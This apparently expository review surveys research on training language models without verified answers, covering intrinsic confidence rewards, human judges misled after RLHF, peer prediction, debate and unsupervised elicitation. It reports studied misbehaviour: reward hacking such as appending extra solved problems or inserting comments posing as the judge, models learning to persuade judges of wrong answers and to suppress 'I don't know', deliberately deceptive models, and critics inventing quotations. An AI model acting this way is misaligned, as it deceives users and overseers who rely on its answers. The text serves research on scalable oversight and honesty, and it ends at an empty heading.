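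The five rewards failed in three ways. Performance declined gradually under voting and self-certainty, which lasted longest. A reward equal to the probability of the whole solution made answers too short, because each added token lowers that probability. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, and fifty have 0.5%. The two entropy rewards, which average over tokens, led to repetition. If a solution of 10 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 90 tokens of predictable filler can lower the average to almost 0.05.

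He et al. trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 MATH500 problems for 100 rounds, using an entropy reward, to see whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces preferences. They looked at the model's top answer, which it gives when it always picks the most likely token. In 22 cases the top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became surer of it. The top answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. The direction of change depended on the samples with the highest reward. If these were usually right, the model moved towards the right answer even when its top answer had been wrong.

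Training a model on its wrong answers can still help it solve other problems. He et al. trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and the model learned to solve two other problems it had been getting wrong. But both of those problems had also gone from wrong to right in the first experiment, so they were already known to benefit from sharpening. Randomly chosen test problems would have been a fairer check.

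### Why small data sets hold up

The collapse depends on how many different problems the model trains on. With 600 updates in every run, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same in all three repetitions. Training on 32 problems also changed the model less, with a final divergence from the original model of 0.057, about half that of the run with 512 problems. He and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few problems memorises its answers to them without changing how it approaches others.

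This makes intrinsic rewards more suitable for adapting a model to a small set of questions it is about to answer. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, a US school competition, improved the model's results on those problems and on AIME 2024 without a collapse. When the model was trained on the full set of 17,000 problems with the same batch size, its results rose and then fell, as usual.

In the most extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its answers. After 100 updates, the voted answers used as labels were consistently wrong, but the model still got better at the two competition tests it hadn't trained on. Because the labels were false, the information in them can't explain this gain. As with random rewards, the training must have improved something else, perhaps the format of the answers or the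 length of the reasoning. An early gain on a maths test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything true from its own confidence.

### Frozen or moving, short or long

Tian and colleagues used a frozen model to measure confidence, so the signal couldn't drift during training. Zhao and colleagues found that freezing the scoring model doesn't guarantee stable training. In one experiment, they scored solutions with the original model instead of the one in training. Around the hundredth update, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This raised its score, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. When the scoring model was updated along with the model in training, the run stayed stable.

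The difference is that Tian and colleagues scored a fixed set of texts once, before training began, so training could not reward new texts that the scorer overrated. Reinforcement learning generates and scores new texts at every step, so it will eventually reward texts that exploit any weakness in a frozen scorer. A scorer that is updated along with the model is harder to exploit in this way, but it can gradually adopt the model's errors and then reinforce them.

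Zhao and colleagues conclude that a moving scorer prevents this kind of exploitation, but their runs were short. One pass through their 7,500 problems takes about 59 updates, whereas the most stable run by He and colleagues lasted around 1,000 before it collapsed. Training length and settings may also explain why the two 2025 papers disagree about entropy as a reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues found it the best of the intrinsic rewards they compared, while Zhao and colleagues reported that it caused a catastrophic collapse.

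Whether the training destroys the uncertainty signal may also depend on when the signal is measured. Before any collapse, self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones on MATH500 better in the model that Zhao and colleagues trained on self-certainty than in the model trained on correct answers.

How long a model can train before collapsing also depends on how well its initial confidence matches its correctness. In tests by He and colleagues, the base model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates of voting, while a version with supervised fine-tuning improved first and collapsed later. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by update 200, but a version fine-tuned on reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed stable for the whole run, so collapse isn't inevitable within a practical amount of training.

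Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using the number of updates before collapse to test a model's potential, which takes less than a fifth of the tokens of full training. They define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the rewards falls below 1%. Measuring that accuracy requires the correct answers, although they describe the test as needing no labels.

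Voting and GRPO compare only answers to the same question, so they depend on how often the model's most likely answer is correct. AUROC usually compares answers to different questions, so a model can score well by being less confident on hard questions. A model that is unsure only on the questions it gets wrong would have an excellent AUROC, but voting would still reinforce its wrong answers.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to train reasoning models with less human input, also warns that rewarding certainty or agreement can reinforce mistakes that a model's outputs share. Agreement between different models could also serve as a reward, which would help to the extent that their mistakes differ.

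### Removing the wrong labels

If wrong votes cause the collapse, removing them should prevent it. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (May 2026) on three Qwen3 base models and Phi4-mini-instruct. With ordinary voting, the share of correct votes fell steadily before accuracy dropped sharply. When they gave zero weight to problems with wrong votes, training was stable on the Qwen3 models, and Phi4-mini-instruct followed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that wrong votes cause the collapse, but the method still needs labels, because it uses the correct answers to find the wrong votes.

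They then tested how much a limited number of correct answers would help. Using correct labels for a random 20% of the problems and votes for the rest hardly helped. Training on the labelled problems alone worked better, so including the votes made the results worse.

Some labels are worth more than others. Wang and colleagues measure a label's value as the distance between GRPO's advantages (positive for answers to encourage, negative for the others) under the correct answer, $A$, and under the vote, $\tilde A$:

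$$s=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$$

Suppose five of eight samples agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are right, the vote reinforces only the five wrong samples, and $s$ is 5.7, the highest possible value. If none of the eight is right, $s$ is 2.8. The label can then stop the model from learning the error, but there is no right sample to reinforce.

Computing $s$ requires the correct answer, so the method, CARE, predicts $s$ instead. A small classifier uses the model's activations, the length of the solutions and the spread of answers to estimate whether a vote is right. CARE keeps the most reliable votes, 10% to 25% of the total on maths, in the training data. A second classifier picks the problems where a label should help most, up to 20% of the total, and CARE discards the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

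| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, with labels for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, with labels for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Labels for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

The stated goal was to use the best checkpoint of each run, so the rows with votes probably leave out most of the damage from later collapse. On the largest model, CARE came within one percentage point of full labelling. CARE has an advantage over voting because it uses the activations, which can still show that an answer is doubtful when all the samples agree. But its classifiers learn from the labelled problems, so one problem in five still needs a known correct answer.

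## Human judges who cannot check the answer

Most preference training has no answer key and relies on people who read an answer for a few minutes and decide whether they believe it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people approved more of a model's answers after it was trained on such judgements, although hardly more of the answers were right. If a reward works this way, even a model that knows exactly how likely it is to be right earns the most reward by guessing.

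### More approval, same accuracy

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth. The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as right if it passed all the tests for its problem.

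The team started from two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 for reading and Deepseek-Coder for programs. They fine-tuned both on example answers and then trained them with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers and a general one trained on the preferences of visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had judged programs in much the same way, writing 2.4 simple tests each on average. This simulated reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

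The final judges had no part in the training. They judged outputs from the models before and after PPO on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing which model had produced which output. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

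| Setup | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

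Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained model, so a few gullible judges can't explain the result. The judges didn't try less hard either, since they used the full three minutes for both models on the reading task and spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose, and judges' approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the reward caused the result, rather than PPO itself.

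The judges' pay may have affected the levels, though. For programs, a correct verdict with full confidence earned \$9, a wrong one \$1 and "unsure" \$2. A judge who thought the odds were even could therefore expect \$5 on average for claiming certainty, but only \$2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a proper scoring rule and that they wanted to discourage "unsure".

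### What these judges would teach about abstaining

The models in this experiment couldn't abstain. Suppose they could, and that an approved answer earned 1 point, a rejected one −1 and "I don't know" 0. If judges approve every right answer and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, then by the threshold from the theory of rewards, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the probability $p$ of being right is above $(1-2f)/(2-2f)$. At $f=0.41$, the rate before training with the task-specific reward, the threshold is about 15%, compared with 50% for reliable judges. At $f=0.65$, the rate after training, answering always scores higher on average. Even a model that was certain its answer was wrong would earn an average of 0.30 points for giving it.

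These thresholds are an illustration built on the study's figures, and one assumption behind them is clearly false, since the judges also rejected many right answers. If they approve a share $g$ of the right answers, and $g$ is larger than $f$, answering pays when

$$p>\frac{1-2f}{2\,(g-f)}$$

If judges reject right answers as often as they approve wrong ones, the threshold stays at 50%, however noisy their judgments are, as long as they do better than chance. It falls only when they approve wrong answers more often than they reject right ones.

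The study's error rates allow a rough estimate of $g$. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) put the accuracy of the original reading models at about 50% and the starting programming model at about 35%. With half the reading answers right, an error rate of 58.5% implies that judges rejected about 52% of the right answers after task-specific training. The table shows the confidence above which answering is worthwhile, before and after training.

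| Setup | If judges approve all right answers | With estimated rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 15% → always pays | 63% → reversed |
| Reading, general reward | 6% → always pays | 18% → always pays |
| Programs | 29% → 4% | 57% → 20% |

"Reversed" means judges approved a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so answering would be worthwhile only when the model was less than about 89% sure. The estimates are imprecise, since both reading rows start with the same model but give thresholds of 63% and 18%. But under either assumption, training made guessing more attractive in every setup.

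A more accurate estimate of $p$ wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the model has the exact value of $p$, and the best policy is still to answer even when $p$ is close to zero. The obstacle is therefore the reward rather than the uncertainty signal.

A larger penalty for rejected answers could in principle restore the 50% threshold. If judges approve all right answers, the penalty has to be $(1+f)/(1-f)$, which is 2.4 points at $f=0.41$ and 4.7 points at $f=0.65$. But $f$ rises during training, so a developer who measured it beforehand and set the penalty at 2.4 would end up with a threshold of about 15%.

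Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect the wrong programs from the model's activations, and it did little better than chance. This is weak evidence that the signal had gone too, because they trained the probe on true and false answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", following an earlier method for catching deliberately sabotaged models. A probe trained on right and wrong programs might have done better.

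### The missing passages

Chandna and colleagues found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the program cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no part of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

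They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. When they reintroduced the missing-text problems but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies still shorten texts in training, and that a reward model that isn't given the passage stands in for people who have no time to check a long document.

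The critique convincingly limits how far the result applies. An experiment in which the model's input omits most of the text it needs is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, and the effect on reading would probably differ in size there. The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, but Chandna and colleagues doubt that these limits explain most of the effect. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, the task-specific reward or the human evaluation.

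A model that has seen only a tenth of a story should usually answer "I don't know", but a judge who hasn't seen the story can't tell whether it should. In the corrected run, both the model and the judge had the text, and the model learned to answer correctly. The run didn't test what happens when the model has the text and the judge doesn't.

### When the model can see that it doesn't know

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this. A simulated shopper asks an assistant whether a product has a certain feature, and the assistant has a table that lists the feature as present, absent or unknown. The researchers compared Llama-3-8B's claims before and after RLHF.

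| The assistant's table | Claims the feature is there | Says it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| Information missing | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

So the model usually said it did not know before training, and rarely did afterwards. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from its probabilities on a multiple-choice version of the question. After training, the model's claims were much less closely related to these beliefs, and the researchers conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. This is the clearest evidence that a reward can suppress "I don't know" while the information behind that answer remains available.

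The reward came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier study by the same team. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and compared conversations before learning whether the purchase met its needs. As PPO training went on, satisfaction rose, but the real value of the purchases fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. The judges were simulated, and the assistant had an obvious reason to please in this setting. The prompt also specified what the assistant did not know. A model that has to recognize that it doesn't remember a fact, as with the 1948 gymnastics medal, has a harder task.

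### Why noise can spare accuracy but not abstention

Several studies from 2026 suggest that training can tolerate very unreliable judges. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO with a judge that makes random errors. In their analysis, accuracy improves if the judge approves right answers more often than wrong ones, and falls if it approves wrong answers more often. Experiments on Python programs showed the same turning point. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), randomly approving 50% of the wrong programs instead of 5% lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.878 when the judge rejected few right ones. That comparison used a single run per setting.

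Real errors aren't random, but they don't always do damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested training with weak test suites that let some wrong programs through, and the share of such programs didn't grow in any of the three model families. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), helps reconcile these findings with those of Wen and colleagues. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a model can learn to trigger may stall training or make it collapse, even if they are rare at first. The rise in approved wrong answers from 41% to 65% looks like a result of errors the model learned to trigger.

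These results concern the choice between right and wrong answers, but whether a model learns to abstain depends on how the rewards for answering and abstaining compare. Suppose a judge approves 95% of right programs and 50% of wrong ones. Right programs earn more on average, so the model learns to write more of them. But a wrong program earns 0 on average, the same as "I don't know", so answering earns more on average than abstaining whenever the program has any chance of being right. Training with such a judge can therefore improve the model's programming while teaching it never to abstain.

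### Stronger models and judges with help

There is less evidence on larger models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. They trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and the leading commercial models about 0.6. Across the study, methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which shows that large models too can become more convincing without informing people better. The study doesn't show how much ordinary RLHF would contribute to this, because the researchers had told the models to persuade, and picking replies, unlike RLHF, doesn't change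 a model's weights.

Help from an AI doesn't necessarily make judges more reliable. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban before and after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was right on three of each person's four questions. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the chatbot's 75%. In the 192 cases where the chatbot was wrong, people ended up right 72 times. If the other 120 cases count as approval, $f$ is about 63%, close to the rate that Wen and colleagues measured after training. However, the judges' only help came from the model they were judging.

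*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a better-designed system that was more accurate than people alone. People used the web to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. When agreement among the AI rater's sampled verdicts was low, the researchers passed the sentence to people and showed them the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict. The combined accuracy was 91.3%. Showing people the AI's verdict and reasoning made them follow it too readily when it was wrong.

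That study also suggests that Wen and colleagues' time limit was not unusually harsh. In the first round, raters checked about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes, though a sentence takes less checking than an argument about a long story. With practice, unassisted raters improved to 82.7% accuracy. By then, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate.

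Jain and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings. Gemini had not been tuned to win these raters' approval, so its sentences are more like Wen and colleagues' outputs before PPO than after it.

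## Ways to train for truth without checking answers

If people approve wrong answers, a developer who wants a truthful model needs another source of information about what is true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) described this problem. The usual methods train a model either to imitate what people write or to satisfy people who judge whether its statements are true. As models come to know more than their supervisors, those judgements become less useful. In the extreme case, the supervisor is like a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

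Evans and colleagues call a model truthful if its statements are true, and honest if they match its beliefs. They prefer truthfulness as the standard, partly because rewarding an honest model for stating a falsehood gives it an incentive to believe that falsehood. Most substitutes for human judgement that researchers have tested since rely on what models already believe. These methods can make a model more honest, but they correct a false belief only if it conflicts with another of the model's beliefs or with another model's answer.

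The paper suggested that people could supervise models with help from other models, or that developers could build models transparent enough for a kind of lie detector to work. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training with detectors that read a model's activations can teach the model either to be honest or to evade the detector, depending on the training conditions.

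### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction comes from research on how to pay a crowd for reports that nobody can verify. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, gives the example of people who measure pollution at places without an official monitor. Peer prediction pays them for reports that help predict other people's reports. Paying them for agreement doesn't work, because they can all report the same value without measuring anything.

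Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this to language models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which can be very small, then estimates the probability of one model's answer $A_t$ twice, before and after reading another model's answer $A_s$. The model that wrote $A_s$ receives

$$S=\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the probability of $A_t$ from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. If the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is $-\ln 2$, or about −0.69. The procedure averages these scores over every pair of models. When the scoring model is already certain what $A_t$ will be, no answer can earn a positive score. A stock answer that every model always gives therefore scores zero, whereas majority voting would give it the full reward.

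The information about truth comes from how the models' answers are related. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes others will make, but someone who falls for the trick can't reconstruct the right solution. Qiu and colleagues restate a theorem for the case where all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are related. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by changing only its own answers, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Other equilibria can give the same reward, however. For example, if every model swapped "true" and "false" and the scoring model accounted for the swap, the answers would predict one another just as well. A second theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided the pool of models is large and varied. Neither theorem covers collusion, in which several models change their answers together.

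"Honest" in these theorems means reporting what one believes, so the theorems don't protect against an error that the models share. Suppose the scoring model gives a 90% probability that another model will name Switzerland as the 1948 gymnastics champion. If a model correctly answers "Finland" and this lowers the probability to 60%, the model loses $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41 points. A model that answers "Switzerland" can gain up to 0.11 points.

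Deliberate errors can also score higher than honest answers if enough models make them. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, a single copy told to deceive scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies deceived, they scored higher. A scoring model with 0.36 billion parameters still gave the honest copies higher scores when two of the four deceived, but results were mixed when three did.

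### Repairing a deceptive model

For their training test, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. They first made Llama-3.1-8B deceptive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To build preference pairs, they had four copies of Llama answer the questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers using a 0.135-billion-parameter model, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. DPO on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers then recovered most of the lost accuracy. It did better than DPO on pairs ranked by either the same small model acting as an ordinary judge or a 7-billion-parameter judge.

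The model could answer correctly before the researchers trained it to deceive, so peer-prediction training restored that ability. The same training had little effect on ordinary models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that peer prediction can distinguish lies from sincere answers when most of the pool is sincere, but weak evidence that it can correct sincere mistakes, which account for most made-up facts.

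The comparison with model judges depends heavily on model size. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlate with answer correctness, for answering models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of scoring model (billions) | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Ordinary judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

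Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even for good scores, so the differences between these correlations matter more than their size. In tests with deceptive models, ordinary judges did worse than chance when the deceiver was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked at size ratios above 100. The proposed explanation is that a scoring model that can solve a question gains little from reading another answer. A model that can't solve it relies on what it reads, so a deceptive answer worsens its prediction more and gets a lower score.

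This is encouraging for anyone who has to supervise a model much stronger than any trusted judge. But the 7-billion-parameter model's scores were higher for wrong answers, so a trainer who picked it would reward mistakes. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the scoring model on a small set of questions with known answers. This requires some labels and assumes that the chosen model will also work on questions without them. The subject matters too. When they averaged scores and accuracy by subject area, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, which includes the question about the gymnastics medal.

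Goel tested a related method that needs only one model. It divides an answer's probability given the question by its probability given almost no context, such as a lone question mark. Asked which Dutch city houses the government, a model may lean towards Amsterdam because Amsterdam is mentioned so often. If it gives Amsterdam 50% and The Hague 40%, but would give them 10% and 1% without the question, the ratios are 5 and 40, so the method chooses The Hague. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, using these ratios to choose among the listed answers raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models by up to 24 percentage points. Goel didn't train on the scores.

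### Two sides before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models that know more than their judges. Two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and the judge decides which answer is right. To favor true answers, debate relies on the judge's ability to follow an argument and on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an equally able opponent.

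*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The debaters had access to the story, which was hidden from the judge. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
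|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. This matters for training because any reward for approval selects for persuasion. But the debaters could quote the story they were debating, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some evidence they could rely on.

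Debate gives weaker results when the judge lacks expertise rather than access to a text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people on unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3%, which is below chance, to 57.6%. A single adviser made no clear difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups whose members voted with different weights did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

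Debate gave mixed results with model judges. When the judges received no planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance ($p=0.068$). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for such differences. In its tests, debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tried to verify the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

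The single adviser is also a weak baseline, because it has to defend whichever answer the researchers assign, whereas a real assistant gives its own best answer. As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people did better with a special procedure than by consulting a strong modern model that was free to choose its answer. The study by Carro and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, since its adviser also argued for assigned answers.

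### Training on the outcome of debates

These experiments changed what the judge saw without changing the model that answered. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that training models to debate made the judge more accurate, whereas earlier training work had shown no significant gain. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to argue for, so the training didn't directly reward choosing the right one.

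In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style maths problems and, in a separate role, to write a short critique of each solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes were in favour, for example, the solver got 0.75 points and the critic got 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

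With the critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw no critique and 77.3% when correct answers determined the reward. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a weak judge. It also kept accuracy close to its peak as training continued. Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments posing as the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because someone who can't check answers doesn't know when to stop training.

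The result depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training. They point to concurrent work in which the solver improved but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections. When they weakened their own judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply then brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

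In one preliminary experiment directly relevant to preference training, they showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would help the judge see the faults in an incorrect one. The model learned to exploit these comparisons faster than verdicts on single solutions, because the judge's preferences depended partly on things other than correctness. Their experiments didn't test abstention, because they told the solver that every question was solvable.

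### From easy questions to hard ones

Another approach uses an answer key, but only for questions that people can answer. A trainer teaches a model to separate true from false on easy questions and hopes that it applies the same distinction to hard ones. This transfer isn't guaranteed, since the trivia probe by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues failed on maths.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder tasks. One task was to rank harmless sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. On Llama 3.1 70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. Methods that learned from unlabelled command sequences got no higher than 0.75 when at least 99% of those sequences were harmless,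 as they would be in practice. Training on the simple statements had an advantage because it didn't depend on that mix. But on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67.

The probe also failed on political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Although the prompt was about whether each statement was factually correct, the probe's classifications matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the statements contained a more prominent contrast than truth, the distinction the probe had learned from numbers evidently tracked something else.

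Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor's labels for the hard questions themselves, even though some are wrong. The stronger model is meant to learn what the supervisor was trying to label without copying the errors. Canavan and colleagues didn't test such methods, but Kenton and colleagues' run without a critic is a similar case in reinforcement learning. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The solver started slightly below that and, trained only on the judge's verdicts, reached 72.6% before it learned to exploit them. A weak supervisor can evidently improve a model beyond the supervisor's own level, though the improvement in this run didn't last.

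### Labels that fit together

A trainer can also do without labels altogether and look for a set of answers that support one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method internal coherence maximisation. (The lead author, Jiaxin Wen, also led the study of misled judges.) It assigns "true" or "false" to each of a few thousand claims and rates the whole set $D$ by

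$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\bigl(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\bigr)-I(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label, and $P$ is the probability a pretrained model assigns to that label, conditioned on the other claims and their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both labelled "true". For four claims, the log-probabilities sum to −0.42 if the model gives every label 90% probability, and to −2.04 if it gives every label 60%. Multiplying by the usual starting weight of $\alpha=50$ gives −21 and −102.

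By comparison, a contradiction lowers $U$ by only a point or two, so the method repairs contradictions directly. It starts with eight random labels, picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and fixes any conflict with existing labels. It keeps the change if $U$ rises, and sometimes if it falls, which helps the search recover from poor initial labels. The model then trains on the final labels. Without the check for contradictions, the search sometimes ends with the same label on every claim, because identical labels are also perfectly predictable.

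The table shows accuracy after training on three kinds of labels. The tasks were to identify correct maths solutions, true answers on TruthfulQA, the better of two chatbot replies, and which of two blog posts a man had written.

| Task | Model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | Human or benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
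| Chatbot replies | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

For the chatbot replies, the labels in the last column came from individual annotators and produced a less accurate model than the model's own labels did. The task on gender is especially informative because people are bad at it. Five annotators got 60% of the test pairs right, and only 53.8% of the pairs meant as training examples. Examples with these human labels didn't bring out the model's full ability, which is also evidence against the hope that a strong model will perform well despite a weak supervisor's mistakes.

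Wen and colleagues then had a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. But the scores came from another reward model, so they don't directly measure how many of the claims in the replies were true.

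The method finds only distinctions that are already prominent in the pretrained model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates debate, repeated self-labelling and the method of Wen and colleagues to a search for the behaviour that, taken as a whole, has the highest probability under a pretrained model. On this account, the information about truth comes from pretraining. If the pretraining text repeats an error in many places, the error fits with the rest, and nothing in the search favours removing it.

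### When something is more prominent than truth

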